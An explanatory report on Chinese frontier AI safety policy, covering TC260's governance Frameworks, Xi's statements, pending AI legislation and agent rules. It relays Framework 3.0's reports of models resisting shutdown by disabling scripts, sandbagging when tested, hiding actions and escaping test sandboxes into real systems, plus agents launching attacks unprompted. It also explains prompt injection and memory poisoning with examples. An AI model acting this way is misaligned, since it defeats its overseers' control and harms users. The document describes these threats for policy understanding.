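# Chinese Research and Policy on Frontier AI Safety, Intelligence Explosion and Autonomous Agents

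## Who writes about AI safety in China, and what the terms mean

Chinese research and policy on frontier AI safety consists of the laws, standards, speeches, papers, experiments and company practices that people in China use to address the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of those dangers come from AI systems that escape human control, improve themselves or act on their own. Leading Chinese scientists began discussing these dangers publicly in about 2020, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for a system of AI safety oversight. In September 2026 the White House announced that the US and Chinese governments would hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for incidents (Lee 2026, *Is China Having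 an AI Safety Debate?*).

Foreign observers disagree about how much concern lies behind Chinese work on AI safety. *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that its author often hears both that China cares less about AI risk than the West does and that China has now started to take it seriously. The author finds evidence for both claims. Part of the confusion comes from translation.

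### Safety, security and anquan

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both safety and security. English speakers usually use "safety" for protection from unintended harm, such as a faulty medical model recommending the wrong dose, and "security" for protection from deliberate harm, such as a hacker taking over that model. Chinese officials also use anquan for the security of the state and of party rule. A paper on "AI anquan" may therefore be about runaway AI, stolen data or chatbots that discuss forbidden political topics.

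The official notice of the latest AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of non-binding guidelines, contains a typical ambiguity. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters followed the principle of 强化风险意识、确保安全可控. This can be translated as "strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is safe and controllable", but "secure" would be just as correct as "safe". An English reader would take "safe" to mean that engineers can stop a system that misbehaves, and "secure" to mean that a government keeps hackers and foreign powers away from a technology it commands. Sheehan notes that senior leaders used a very similar phrase for years in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control.

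Translators differ on when to use "safety" and when to use "security". *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, the first edition of the guidelines from the standards committee TC260, uses "safety" in its English title and "security" in its first principle. The law firm Haynes Boone used "security" when it translated the same title in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear, as does the translator of ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

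Readers who assume that anquan means "safety" in the Western sense can badly misread Chinese texts. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, examined a standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. Developers who follow it guard against 31 risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they update at least once a month. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list of risks. In a set of sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped to write, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. The China Media Project therefore warns against assuming that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. The standard is good evidence of what the regulator checks first, but much weaker evidence of what a Chinese computer scientist means by anquan in a paper on AI that resists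 shutdown.

The surrounding text often shows what anquan means. The party's 2024 call for AI anquan oversight appeared near food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, while a different section dealt with AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded from this that the drafters had large-scale public dangers in mind, though not necessarily the loss of control that worries Western researchers.

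### Agents, loss of control and superintelligence

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a mailbox. For example, an agent can book a flight that a chatbot would only suggest. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An owner begins to lose control of an agent when it has copied itself to machines the owner cannot reach. An agent that deletes the wrong files is still under control if its owner can switch it off.

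Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems develop better AI systems, which are then better at developing the next ones. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) describes the fear that this loop could speed up until people no longer control it. An intelligence explosion is the very fast growth in capability that the loop could cause. The loop might not cause an explosion, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or computing power could run short. A company can therefore work on recursive self-improvement and still regard an explosion as remote, as Chinese AI companies do according to Chan.

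Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Since September 2026 the US government has also used the word more loosely. The White House named its new talks with Beijing the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the incident channel that Lee describes has the same label, although any incident in the near future would involve less capable systems.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot recall copies once people have downloaded them, and users can remove safeguards. Chinese companies release many such models. According to Polk and Schaefer's summary in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are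 built on Chinese ones.

### The institutions

Many agencies in China share responsibility for frontier AI risk, and no single body is in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis, places Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making group, at the top of this system. They steer the ministries through party commissions. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the commission that oversees cyberspace, and Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, works through another that coordinates science and technology.

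The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) answers to the cyberspace commission and is the lead AI regulator. It controls online content, data security and algorithms, and companies must file generative AI services with it before launching them to the public. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why Chinese AI regulation began with content.

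TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under CAC guidance and writes many of the technical rules. In a study of the committee's guidelines, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. For the latest edition, TC260 brought in a research academy, a CAC technical centre, scientific institutes and companies, so its publications reflect negotiation among many parties. CNCERT, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, warns the public about attacks and vulnerable software. It issued the 2025 edition jointly with TC260.

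The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approaches AI through industrial policy. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also tests products, and ChinAI reports that CAICT invited companies to register for a first round of safety/security assessments in 2026. The ministry set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety, so its remit now overlaps with TC260's.

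The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and threats to the state. An affiliated think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), publishes on AI and international security. The police ministry enforces network security, and the armed forces follow AI through their own channels. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad, but Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the other agencies. It relies on outsiders for expertise, including the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University.

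Much of the technical research comes from universities and state-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the newer Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Sheehan observes that academics fill government advisory bodies in China and have more influence on policy than their American peers, while business leaders have less than theirs. In a separate study, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes several senior scientists at these institutions as policy entrepreneurs whose years of effort produced CnAISDA, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

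Companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) build most of China's leading models and also help write the rules. The China Media Project found that 10 of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the generative AI standard.

Asia Society's main finding about both the Chinese and American systems is that the people with the expertise to evaluate a frontier model and the people with the authority to give orders are mostly different people. A foreign reader can therefore infer little about what the CAC will require from a strong warning by a Shanghai laboratory.

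Much of what foreigners know about AI safety in China comes from Concordia AI, a private research group in Beijing that calls itself a social enterprise. It publishes a regular English newsletter called *AI Safety in China*, a yearly report on the state of the field, and its own evaluations of frontier models. Asia Society cites the group repeatedly and calls it the most active unofficial connector between the Chinese and foreign safety communities. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, reports that a delegation from the group briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026.

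Concordia AI also takes part in the work it reports on. It wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it wants cooperation on frontier risks to succeed. Others can check its translations and test results, so its involvement is no reason to distrust them. But because of the subjects it chooses, someone who reads only Concordia AI will probably overestimate how much of the Chinese debate concerns catastrophic risk. Few other groups could correct that impression, since independent safety organisations in China have "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk.

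### From binding law to expert opinion

Chinese documents on AI differ greatly in legal force, and English-language news reports often don't say which kind they are describing. Laws passed by the National People's Congress, the legislature, carry the most force. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* cites a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention and security supervision. The amendment gives companies no detailed duties. A general AI law has appeared in the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has come out.

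Regulations from the CAC and other agencies are binding on companies. In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI listed the main ones at that time, which covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. Below the regulations, national standards supply technical detail. Companies must comply with mandatory standards, such as the one on labels for AI-generated content, while recommended standards are formally voluntary. Guidance, which includes TC260's Framework and technical documents, has less force than standards. Expert opinion has the least force, and includes journal articles, think-tank reports and the complete draft AI laws that two groups of Chinese scholars have written on their own initiative.

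Party decisions fall outside this ranking. They create no legal duty for companies, but ministries treat them as instructions. Ng counts the resolutions of the party's plenary meetings among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks.

Documents with low formal status can also have more force than that status suggests. Developers have to assess their own services before registering them, and Ng explains that in 2024 those assessments largely followed a TC260 technical document. Although the document was formally only guidance, following it became, in effect, a condition of entering the market. But ideas can be dropped when guidance is turned into a formal standard. The TC260 document advised developers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, though it gave no concrete tests for them. When the committee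 began to turn the document into a national standard, the first draft, of May 2024, did not specify those risks.

### What a statement can prove

A Chinese official who writes that AI could escape human control may believe it, or the official's agency may want the job of preventing it. Sheehan describes several parts of the state as rivals for leadership on AI governance, and an agency that defines a new danger has a claim to the budget and powers for dealing with it. TC260's yearly Framework may express its drafters' real views and also serve the CAC in this way.

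Another motive is diplomatic. China signed the declaration on frontier risks at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, which kept it in the international discussions without adding new obligations. Sheehan could not tell whether it signed out of concern or for diplomatic advantage. The motive is similarly unclear in a Foreign Ministry statement that ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported in September. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", but he also said that the United Nations should play the main role in AI governance, which would serve Chinese interests even if AI carried no such risk.

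Dismissive statements are also hard to interpret. In September 2026, Chinese state media ridiculed American calls to slow frontier AI. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in her conversation with Polk that this reaction hid how much AI regulation Beijing was already planning. She thinks Chinese officials take the risks seriously but reject the premise that China's progress is the problem.

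Since motives are so hard to read, it is more useful to ask what followed from a statement. Three tests apply to the evidence from every kind of author:

- **Does it bind anyone?** A rule that can keep a product off the market counts for more than a principle in a speech.
- **Does it cost anything?** A company that delays a release, or a ministry that pays for research it could have left undone, gives up something of value. The summit of September 2026 did poorly here, since, as Lee points out, neither government agreed to slow anything down.
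- **Does it lead to testing?** Someone who takes a danger seriously will sooner or later try to measure it, and published results allow outsiders to check the work.

The tests have to be applied to each risk separately. China's controls on political content pass all three because they bind companies, cost them money and come with thousands of test questions. This shows nothing about loss of control, except that the state has the machinery to act on it. Ng made this point about biological weapons, noting that regulators could add such risks to the existing self-assessments if they became worried enough. Failing the tests is also weaker evidence than passing them, because concern usually appears in papers and speeches years before it reaches a regulation, and security agencies do not publish their evaluations.

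## State documents and leaders' statements on losing control of AI

Most of what the Chinese state has published about AI escaping human control is either non-binding guidance or speeches and articles by officials. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed of these documents. TC260 has issued a new edition every September since 2024, each describing loss of control as a nearer danger than the previous one did. Binding law contains much less on the subject.

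### Loss of control in the three Frameworks

Chinese white papers on AI standards from 2018 and 2019 had already mentioned threats to humans and algorithmic "self-improvement". Framework 1.0, released on 9 September 2024, went further. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, it said it could not be ruled out that future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, until it competed with humans for control. Most of this is familiar from Western writing on AI risk. Self-awareness is the odd element, since a system could gather resources in pursuit of an ordinary goal without it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* judged that the Framework addressed frontier risks in some depth.

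Framework 2.0 (15 September 2025) added a possible cause of loss of control, in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then begins to acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. This scenario is close to an intelligence explosion but not quite the same, because the leap could also come from a new training method that human researchers had found.

The drafters also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a governing principle of version 2.0. As Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a new appendix on trustworthy AI lists loss of control first. It advises developers to build human control into the critical stages of an AI system, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the drafters suggested circuit breakers that halt a system automatically and a control that lets an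 operator stop it with one click. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The second edition has more than 30 measures, arranged by stage of a system's life. During development, for example, engineers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version.

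Chinese experts who explained the new principle to the public took it to be about human survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the second edition had brought existential risks, such as AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour, into policy. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. The CAC published Wang's commentary on its own website, so it evidently had no objection to this reading, though it may not fully agree with it.

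Framework 2.0 also sorts risks into five levels. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists them as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A capable model that helps run a national power grid would therefore rank far above a simple chatbot in a toy shop. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather abstract, and the framework leaves the details to each sector's regulators.

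TC260 released the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026 at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua. Its preface now says that AI has already shown a 自我递归提升的自加速态势 (literally "a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement"), and asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

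This sentence is remarkable for a document that the CAC supervised, because many researchers outside China still dispute whether such a trend exists. But the preface has only one sentence on the subject, with no example of a system that improves itself and no estimate of how fast the process is moving. The drafters did not predict an intelligence explosion. They called for 关注和警惕 ("attention and vigilance"), which is much weaker than a demand that anyone stop or slow down.

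The document's first box gives more concrete evidence of unexpected autonomous behaviour. According to the industry reports it cites, some models refused to stop when users told them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue their task. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some broke out of their isolated test environments to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside. The document concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and undermines safety testing.

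The box doesn't name any model or company. Its last case closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which The Straits Times mentions in its report. The box shows that Chinese standards writers follow and believe these findings, but it isn't independent evidence that models behave this way, because the drafters relied on published accounts.

According to a second box, on cyberattacks, advanced models in studies and tests have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and got past the limits of the test environment. The surrounding text explains how this could happen without a malicious user. An agent with a legitimate task finds a rule in its way, decides on its own to attack, and carries out the attack. In severe cases, this could cause a large cyber incident without warning. An appendix to 3.0 applies the same concern to the management of agents.

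Version 3.0 divides loss of control between two categories of risk. It lists deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing commands as "inherent" risks of models, alongside hallucination, the tendency to produce false statements. It lists humans losing control of AI altogether as a "derivative" risk, alongside effects on social structures, the environment and ethics. The distinction is useful because engineers can already test a model for deception, but can only plan for a complete loss of control.

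The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (shikong), makes these passages harder to interpret. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. In ordinary Chinese it can mean that a machine no longer runs according to its rules or its owner's wishes, or that people have lost the ability to manage it. A faulty robot arm is 失控 in the first sense, even if a worker can switch it off. TC260 uses the word when discussing both misbehaving agents and the fate of humanity, so a call to "prevent loss of control" may concern either.

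### The other risks in the Frameworks

Loss of control is one of many risks in the Frameworks. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly 30 in the second edition and could not tell how the party ranks them. They note that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they did not expect this to change. Framework 3.0 lists illegal content among the technical faults of AI and warns that a model can produce it because of malicious instructions from attackers or unsuitable training data.

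The document also counts American trade policy as an AI safety risk, though it does not name the United States. It accuses "individual countries", in the part on computing facilities, of using technological monopolies and export controls to block the global AI supply chain. China could then lose access to chips, software, tools and services. This risk fits under the heading of anquan, which means both safety and security, because a country that cannot buy chips has lost some of its security. A Western reader would not expect to find it listed with models that resist shutdown.

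China's commercial interests may have shaped the treatment of open models. In the second edition, the drafters warned that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer called this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but found the proposed remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying. In the third edition, the drafters concede that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that no one can repair every copy. In the same paragraph, they criticise closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone, out of view of outside auditors. Both criticisms are fair, but pairing them suits China, because its companies release many open models while most leading American models are closed.

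The second edition went into more detail on weapons. It acknowledged that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles, and it advised developers to keep sensitive data in these fields out of training. This warning concerns people misusing a model that works as its developer intended, and a developer who followed the advice could still build a model that resists shutdown.

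The Framework's overall aim has stayed the same. Version 3.0 lists promoting AI innovation as the first priority and calls for regulators to tolerate mistakes in new applications, if necessary within a controlled trial (a "sandbox"). It also calls for timely action against risks to human survival and for research towards an international consensus on handling catastrophic AI risks, but none of these provisions is binding on companies.

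### What leaders and ministers have said

Senior officials have been less specific than TC260. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The warning could equally reflect a fear that rivals will cut corners on safety or a desire for Washington to drop its restrictions on Chinese technology.

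Concordia AI has sometimes read a lot into official slogans. Its *AI Safety in China #20* interprets a call for "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" technology, in an early 2025 essay on national security, as a sign of concern about loss of control. The inference is weak because such slogans have a long history in national security. According to Geopolitechs, Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that Xi Jinping had described AI as on the verge of explosive growth. Xi probably meant rapid progress in the technology and its industry rather than an intelligence explosion.

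Xi made his clearest statement on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI gathering. Concordia AI noted that it was his first time attending. In his keynote, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (Xi, 2026), he asked how humans should get along with machines that begin to think. He called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems, and for AI to remain under human control at all times.

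What Xi meant by control is open to question. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), uses "secure and controllable" as the heading for this part of the speech. A contributor to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, observes that "controllability" runs through Chinese AI policy with widely varying meanings, including political control and cybersecurity. But near the end of the speech, Xi said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve 防范失控的措施, "measures to guard against loss of control". That line is hard to read as a reference to censorship or foreign hacking, because he tied the danger to the speed of AI development.

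Safety was one of four themes in the speech. Xi also encouraged open-source development, called for AI that respects different civilisations and offered developing countries 5,000 training places. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In the safety passage, he objected to countries that define national security too broadly in AI and put their own security above that of others. Chinese officials usually direct this complaint at the United States.

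Xi's speech creates no duties for companies, but officials began to repeat it within weeks. On 31 July, Jiang Yi, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. 黃 reported the remarks for a Hong Kong news agency in *發改委：加快推動國家人工智能應用中試基地布局建設*. In September, TC260 copied most of Xi's sentence about these systems and human control into the Framework's principle on preventing loss of control. The Framework's preface opens with a passage from the same speech and refers to his questions about life with thinking machines.

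Xi's speech, however, does not warn about recursive self-improvement. TC260's experts seem to have added that warning themselves, so it shows what they believe and what the CAC was willing to let them publish, but it should not be attributed to Xi.

Xi repeated the message about human control at the White House on 24 September, where he urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Lee recounts that earlier that month his Foreign Ministry had dismissed American proposals to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". These positions are compatible, because a government can want every AI system to have a reliable off switch and still refuse to slow their development, especially when it believes it is behind.

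In an article of 13 September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, an opinion piece by Sacks, a fellow of the US think tank New America, adds that Chen described AI as a weapon of "cognitive warfare" with which hostile forces could invent political rumours and stir up confrontation. In the passages these two accounts relay, the danger comes from foreigners using AI they control, rather than from a loss of control. Chen's article and Framework 3.0 appeared one day apart and both express fears about AI security, but they call for different defences.

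Sacks uses the contrast to argue against the common Western view that China protects only the party. She points to a September 2026 report on frontier AI risk with links to the CAC. It covers attacks on energy, transport and health care, as well as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and recommends evaluations before deployment and monitoring afterwards. On 10 September Concordia AI headlined its Brief #28 "China’s AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" (AIxBio refers to the use of AI in biology), quite possibly about the same report. An earlier report, by about 40 Chinese and foreign experts, came out of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it warned of risks to "even human survival" and of losing control as AI approaches superintelligence. These are expert reports that a regulator has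 sponsored or hosted, so they show companies what the regulator's advisers worry about but carry no penalties.

China's diplomats have concentrated on military uses of AI, which the government also discussed in its arms-control white paper of late 2025. In September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, asked governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. Governments could lose control of events in such a race even if every weapon followed its operators' orders.

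### Whether guidance becomes binding

A sceptic can object that these statements require little of anyone. TC260 can write that AI might seek power over humanity without any company having to spend money as a result. Geopolitechs suggests that the Framework gets yearly editions because the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and the Framework let it keep its influence over the field through TC260.

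Diplomacy could be another motive. TC260 publishes an official English translation of the Framework, and it wrote the first edition to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan and Singer considered this motive for the second edition but concluded that its main audience was Chinese. TC260 released that edition during a domestic cybersecurity week. At the United Nations meetings a week later, China presented a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI.

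TC260 followed each of the first two editions of the Framework with work on technical standards, which is the best answer to the sceptic. In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some of these standards, on labels for AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks, based on the new levels. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary guidelines on AI risk from the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

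Labels on AI-generated content address deception by people and help the state trace content, which it already wanted to do. The passages on loss of control have had less effect. China's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, were limited to current harms, as the 2024 drafts had been, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

On 22 September 2025, TC260 issued a voluntary emergency-response guideline on how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the guideline does not explicitly address frontier risks, even though the same committee had published a scenario of AI seizing resources only a week earlier. The guideline's grades and procedures could still apply to a runaway AI if TC260 added that case.

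There are some signs that the government's position is changing. Concordia AI reported in early 2025 that frontier risks had entered plans for technical standards, and by 2026 TC260 had set up a working group for AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Matt Sheehan's view in May 2026, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, was that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that the leadership had not yet made up its mind about it. Framework 3.0 came out four months later, and any standards based on its warnings about self-improvement or deceptive models would be the first real test of whether he is still right.

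The binding rules currently have a gap where these warnings matter most. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that most duties depend on whether a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If it does, regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms, and the company may have to pass a security assessment before launch. Framework 3.0 also asks developers to check safety during training, but it gives outside evaluators no legal right to be present. The rules for public services would seem not to cover a laboratory that used a model only internally to build the next one, which is probably where recursive self-improvement would begin.

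### The Cybersecurity Law and the missing AI law

The highest-ranking text that mentions AI safety is the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. Although its AI clause is binding law, the content is close to a policy statement. Concordia AI judged that the clause creates no new obligations for developers and does not address specific dangers, even the use of AI in cyberattacks.

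The clause is typical of how China has legislated on AI. Legal 500 describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write narrow rules for one technology or use at a time and rely on existing data and network laws for the rest. This lets regulators act quickly after a scandal over deepfakes or chatbot companions. It is less suited to loss of control, because the danger may arise during development, before there is a product or a scandal to respond to.

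A general AI law could close the gap, and officials have become steadily more willing to promise one. In 2025 Concordia AI saw "no rush" in the legislative plans. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most laws between the yearly full sessions, still planned only further research. In May the State Council, China's cabinet, promised in its yearly plan to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. But the promise was in the preface, and none of the 14 drafts that the cabinet intended to send to the legislature is about AI, according to the list reproduced in the National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

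The same month, Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng called comprehensive legislation for the "sound development" of AI a priority, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). His phrase suggests a law that would promote the industry as well as restrain it. In July, Jiang Yi of the NDRC spoke of speeding up work on an AI law. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation.

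The most detailed announcement came on 3 November 2026 from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. He said that China would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law and on legislation for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. He also promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). If these standards are mandatory and include development inside the laboratory, they could apply to the systems that the present rules do not cover.

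*Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a fuller account on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, reports that developers and operators would have to manage risks more strictly and be open about safety incidents and vulnerabilities. In return, they would get transition periods and room for supervised experiments. The site presents the planned standards as protection against loss of control, but Caixin's summary of Wang's remarks does not mention loss of control. A duty to disclose incidents would matter either way, because a company that had to report an escaped agent could no longer treat it as a private matter.

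Caixin noted on 4 November that China still had no unified national AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee ended its session two days later with new laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic. The committee's only reported decision on AI was to ratify the agreement setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body in Shanghai.

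## Rules and warnings on autonomous agents

Agents became the most concrete part of Chinese AI safety policy in 2026. Within nine months, Chinese agencies warned the public about one agent program, published a long technical report, set out duties for developers, designed a management scheme and began to draft a mandatory standard. Recursive self-improvement, by comparison, got one sentence in the preface to Framework 3.0.

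China has issued these rules and warnings partly because agents already cause trouble for ordinary people, who will complain if an agent deletes their files or leaks a password. It also already had agencies for handling vulnerable software. In addition, the government wants agents to succeed. It has pushed for the use of AI in every industry since early 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Businesses will hesitate to give real work to agents they can't trust.

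### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent program that people install on their own computer or on a rented cloud server. It spread quickly in China in early 2026. What it can do depends on the access its owner grants, and official warnings give some indication of that access. CNCERT, the emergency response centre for computer networks, warned that OpenClaw could leak data after reading a malicious web page. Such a leak requires the program to have access to both the web and its owner's private information.

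The industry ministry issued the first warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February, about "relatively high security risks" in certain versions. CNCERT issued a broader warning in mid-March. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, it named four dangers: prompt injection, misunderstanding of what the user wants, malicious plug-ins and known vulnerabilities.

Prompt injection is the least familiar of these. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and one hotel's page contains invisible text telling any AI that reads it to send the user's passwords to a certain address. The agent receives both the user's request and the hotel's page as text, so it may follow the hidden instructions instead of the user's. Misunderstandings can cause harm without an attacker. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" a folder may delete the contracts in it.

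A week after CNCERT's warning, the Ministry of State Security published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (安全养殖手册). The title refers to OpenClaw's lobster mascot, and Chinese users called running the program "raising lobsters". The ministry warned that OpenClaw could be used to spread misinformation, a typical concern for an agency that looks for hostile foreign influence. The manual's title drew over a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on the CNCERT warning more than 100,000 times.

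The agencies then moved from warnings to instructions. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a practice guide that covers using OpenClaw, from installation to removal. The AI Industry Alliance concentrated on cloud providers, collecting good practice and running security tests. This focus makes sense because a cloud company can protect thousands of customers by changing its default settings, even if those customers never read any guidance.

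Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, cited OpenClaw in arguing that a good agent should be "an honest risk communicator" and not just a flashy program that can do everything. The agencies' warnings of February and March concerned dangers from attackers, faulty software and misunderstandings, and neither they nor Liu described an agent that tries to escape its owner.

### TC260's working group and agent report

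On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, WG9. Until then, a group for emerging technologies had handled most of this work alongside subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which studies frontier models. His deputies come from a research institute of the police ministry, a state centre that evaluates IT security, CAICT, and CNCERT, which deals with network emergencies. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later, TC260 named agent safety as one of its six priorities for the year.

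Work on rules for agents had begun before OpenClaw sped it up. The software industry's trade association, 中国软件行业协会, had already issued a voluntary standard, *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent*, on 10 October 2025. A national standard on a security framework for agents was also in preparation.

In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety. According to Concordia AI, which is a member of WG9, the report sorts risks by four abilities of an agent (perception, planning, memory and action) and identifies 11 threats, each with countermeasures. Most of the threats are everyday operational problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems.

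TC260 used a similar scheme to classify risks in the agent section of Framework 3.0. In planning, an agent may misread its user's intention, drift away from the task or have its goal hijacked by an attacker. Its memory can be distorted, polluted or stolen. For example, if an attacker plants a note that a supplier has changed its bank account, the agent may act on it weeks later, when nobody remembers where the note came from. An agent's actions depend on outside tools, and a poisoned tool can return false results. The Framework also has an entry for identity and permissions, in place of a separate one for perception. The risks there include stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive authorisation.

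The report's countermeasures include limits on what an agent may do and how independently it may do it, and mechanisms that let people intervene in a running system. Concordia AI interprets these as reflecting some concern about loss of human control. That interpretation is reasonable, but a bank would want the same mechanisms for an agent that was merely unreliable.

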